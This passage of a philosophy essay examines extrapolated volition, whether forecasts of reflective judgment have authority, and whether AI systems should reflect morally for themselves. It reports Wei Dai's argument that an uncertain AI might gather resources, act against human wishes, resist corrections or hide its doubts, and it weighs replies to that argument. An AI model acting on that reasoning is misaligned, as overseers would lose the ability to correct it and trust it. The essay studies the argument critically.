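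Some people go further and argue that a person loses nothing by deferring to such a process. If all the routes of reflection converge, she gets the right answer, and if they don't, no answer is better than another. This is a good argument for someone with no firm views. But if Nadia is already certain that she never wants to put comfort before truth, and half the routes would lead her to give up that view, she risks losing something she cares about now by deferring.

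The comparison with juries has a limit. A jury's verdict counts because the jury actually deliberated. Even if a perfect forecaster knew on the first morning what the jurors would decide, a judge couldn't dismiss them and sentence the defendant.

### Whether a correct forecast has authority

For many purposes, only the conclusion matters. Fred wants a diamond, and he gains nothing by working out for himself which box it is in. People already act on forecasts of what someone would decide, as when doctors ask the family of an unconscious patient what the patient would have wanted. Waiting for people to reach a conclusion themselves can also harm others. Yudkowsky hopes we could use extrapolation to learn which of our ordinary practices will one day horrify us as slavery does now. If we could reliably forecast that in fifty years nearly everyone would be ashamed of keeping chimpanzees in cages,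 it would be hard to justify keeping them there until people came to that view by themselves.

Carlsmith's best counterexample is a novel that reliably turns its readers into egoists without using falsehoods or bad logic. You think of yourself as an altruist, but you learn of a correct prediction that the novel would convert you too, and that you would then believe it had given you an insight. You can still ask whether to read it, and whether its readers have seen something or lost something, because the prediction is one more fact to consider when you answer those questions.

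Carlsmith concludes that people partly create their values by choosing. If the answer to "What should I value?" is "whatever you would value after reflecting", then someone who has finished reflecting has nothing left to consult. At some point they must take a stand without copying it from a further version of themselves. Yudkowsky saw a form of the same problem, since people can't settle a question by asking their volition if they know no other way of answering it. A forecast of Nadia's choice therefore depends on what she would choose without one. If everyone relied on forecasts, the reflection being forecast would be only hypothetical.

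The philosopher Connie Rosati criticised full-information theories on similar grounds. According to Norlin (1995), who reviewed her paper, she argues that a person's good must connect with what they care about. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, says she also claims that the judgments of our fully informed selves lack authority over us. In her view, these theories identify a person with their current motives, but people also have ideals about what kind of person to be, which may conflict with those motives. Beaulieu replies that an ideal is itself one of a person's motives, so the theories can include it. This reply covers ideals a person already holds but is less help to someone still deciding between two.

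Authorship can be given too much weight. Nobody chose their upbringing, and most people formed their deepest attachments, such as those to their parents, without deliberation. Carlsmith also admits that he has no worked-out account of how a choice that follows no standard could avoid being arbitrary. The argument from authorship has little force when a person's aims are clear and only the facts are missing.

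These cases can be separated fairly well by what Yudkowsky calls *distance*, which is how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person as they are now. The last column is an addition to his scheme.

| Distance | What the person would need | Example | How they could check the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | a brief explanation | Fred wants box B | open the box |
| Medium | long education and argument | Fred no longer wants to kill Steve | work through the reasons, perhaps for years |
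| Long | a mind they don't have | Carlsmith's galaxy-sized self wants its mirrors | they can't |

When a person is only a little reflection away from the predicted conclusion, they hardly have to rely on the forecast's authority, because they can adopt the conclusion almost at once. If they are a long way from it, they would have to take everything on trust. The difficult cases are in between, where an assistant that gives its reasons and waits for an answer is doing something different from one that acts on the answer it expects. Hearing the reasons may change the answer, though. Nadia might adopt the predicted view to save effort, or reject it because she dislikes being predictable. The forecast describes the conclusion she would have reached without seeing it, and she may reach a different one after seeing it.

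Yudkowsky thinks that when one human helps another, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" is final, but he didn't extend this to a superintelligence. In his view, a genie that explained why Fred's wish was deadly, and then granted it because Fred insisted, would be little better than a murderer. This is persuasive for deadly wishes, but most requests to an assistant aren't deadly. A company that used the genie example to justify overruling its customers about the tone of a conversation would be claiming a great deal of authority.

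### People who would still disagree

Each forecast so far has concerned one person's life, but a reward model for a public chatbot, or for a system that helps allocate kidneys, affects people who would reach different conclusions on reflection. In *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, Adler (2016) raises such disagreement as a problem for ideal-adviser theories of morality. If moral facts depend on the preferences of a community of idealised advisers, and those advisers can still rank the options differently, someone has to combine their rankings.

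The philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that crowdsourced moral judgments, RLHF and constitutional training all fail to accommodate reasonable moral disagreement. People who disagree with a system's answer to a controversial question could still have two kinds of reason to accept it. The reason could be epistemic, if the system's training method were likely to find the right answer, or political, if the method were a fair way to decide among people who disagree. An election, for example, gives people who voted for the loser a political reason to accept the result. Schuster and Kilov think that none of the three methods gives people either kind of reason.

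The epistemic half looks right for RLHF as developers practise it, since a few dozen contractors are no more likely than other people to be right about abortion. A perfect predictor of reflection would do better, because if it predicted that nearly everyone, starting from very different views, would come to reject a practice after hearing all sides, that would be evidence against the practice. Where people would still disagree after reflection, it would predict the disagreement without showing which side is right.

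Even a perfect prediction of people's reflective judgments would leave open the political question of who decides how to act on them. Suppose a hospital used a perfect model of what its patients would conclude on reflection about kidney allocation, and 70% of them would favour younger recipients. An older patient who is turned down can accept that the figure is correct and still ask who decided that 70% was enough, and where to appeal. A legislature can answer such questions, at least in principle, because voters can remove it. Yudkowsky insisted that the programmers of an AI are ordinary people who deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and he hoped that extrapolating everyone's volition would avoid giving them one. But he also recognised that they would choose the initial definition of extrapolated volition, and that different definitions might lead to different final answers.

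An assistant can often decline to take sides in conversation, but not when it must decide which of two patients gets a kidney. Such decisions are better made by a public body that uses the prediction of reflective judgment as evidence, publishes its reasons and hears appeals. The constitutional method partly meets this standard, since anyone can read the constitution and argue with it, but the company decides whether to change it.

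### Letting AI systems do the reflecting

Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, argues that a generally capable AI will have to reflect for itself instead of predicting what people would conclude. Making a moral judgment means stepping back from one's motives and asking whether acting on them would be right. A system that has learned to predict human moral judgments doesn't do this, because it never questions the goal of predicting them correctly. Sparks thinks such systems risk "calcifying moral thought" by copying the judgments of imperfect people at a particular time. At various times most people have wanted to subordinate others because of their race or sex, and most people today accept terrible treatment of animals.

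A model that really predicted reflection would escape part of this criticism, because it would also predict the changes of mind. But Sparks's deeper point would still apply, that even a machine certain of what would best satisfy human preferences should be able to ask whether that was the right thing to do. He doesn't know how to build such a machine. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent cannot question its reward. An agent that is uncertain about its reward, as in Stuart Russell's proposal, runs into the problem of fully updated deference once it has learned enough.

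Wei Dai, a writer on AI and decision theory, argues that an AI able to think about such questions might be harder to align. Philosophers haven't settled what values are, so a philosophically competent person or AI should be uncertain about it. Some of the possible answers give the AI reason to act against human wishes. If there are objective moral truths, for example, it should presumably follow those when people get them wrong. If an agent's real values are whatever it would endorse on reflection, the AI has real values of its own, which may differ from ours. An AI that takes these possibilities seriously can't be completely sure that it ought to do what humans want. It might sensibly gather resources and keep its options open until it had worked out the answer, as Dai thinks a wise human should.

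Training an AI to be reliably loyal could then damage its philosophical reasoning. It might learn to hold that there are no moral truths, because that view conflicts least with obedience, or to profess uncertainty in general but never apply it to its own goals. It might also notice the conflict and hide its doubts. Corrigibility raises the same problem, since an AI that understood ethics better than its overseers would often have to accept corrections it had good reason to think mistaken. Dai describes the argument as a recent realisation and isn't sure how much weight to give it.

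The weakest step in the argument is the one from uncertainty to independent action. People who are unsure about the foundations of ethics still keep their promises, partly because they know they could be wrong. An AI might reason that if it can't tell whether its own values or ours are the true ones, it shouldn't do anything that would stop people from correcting it later. But we can only hope it would conclude this, because an honest inquiry has no guaranteed result. Another reply is to divide the work. Some systems could do philosophical research without having goals in the world, people and institutions could decide what to do with the results, and other systems could carry out instructions. Dai's conflict would then arise mainly if developers combined these roles in one agent, as commercial demand for capable agents tends to push them to do.

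Carlsmith is more hopeful about a single system and argues for building AIs that do human-like philosophy. AIs will face questions that human practice has never had to settle, such as whether running a thousand copies of a person for an hour and then deleting them harms anyone. They will have to extend concepts like "harm" to these cases, and Carlsmith wants them to do so in ways that people would endorse. Carlsmith describes the typical method as a search for reflective equilibrium, and allows that philosophers may still disagree about how best to fit judgments and principles together.

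A critic of this proposal suspects that the definition of human-like philosophy should not include reflective equilibrium, and cites Peter Singer's 1974 attack on the method. Singer asked why a moral theory should have to fit our intuitions, when many of them may come from discarded religions or from customs that suited past societies. On this view, an AI should look for principles that are convincing in themselves and reject as many common intuitions as it must. Defenders of *wide* reflective equilibrium would answer that their method already lets people discard an intuition when they learn it has a disreputable origin. The two methods could still lead to different conclusions about how much of ordinary morality to keep, so an AI trained in one of them would acquire a position on a question that philosophers dispute.

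Developers would face this choice when they grade an AI's philosophical arguments. If they reward arguments for reaching conclusions that the graders find plausible, the AI will learn to stay close to the graders' intuitions. In 1800, an AI that argued well for the equality of women would have scored badly with most graders. Rewarding rigour regardless of the conclusion avoids that problem but gives a high score to any clever argument for something monstrous. Human philosophers face the same choice when they referee each other's papers, but a bad decision there holds back only one paper.
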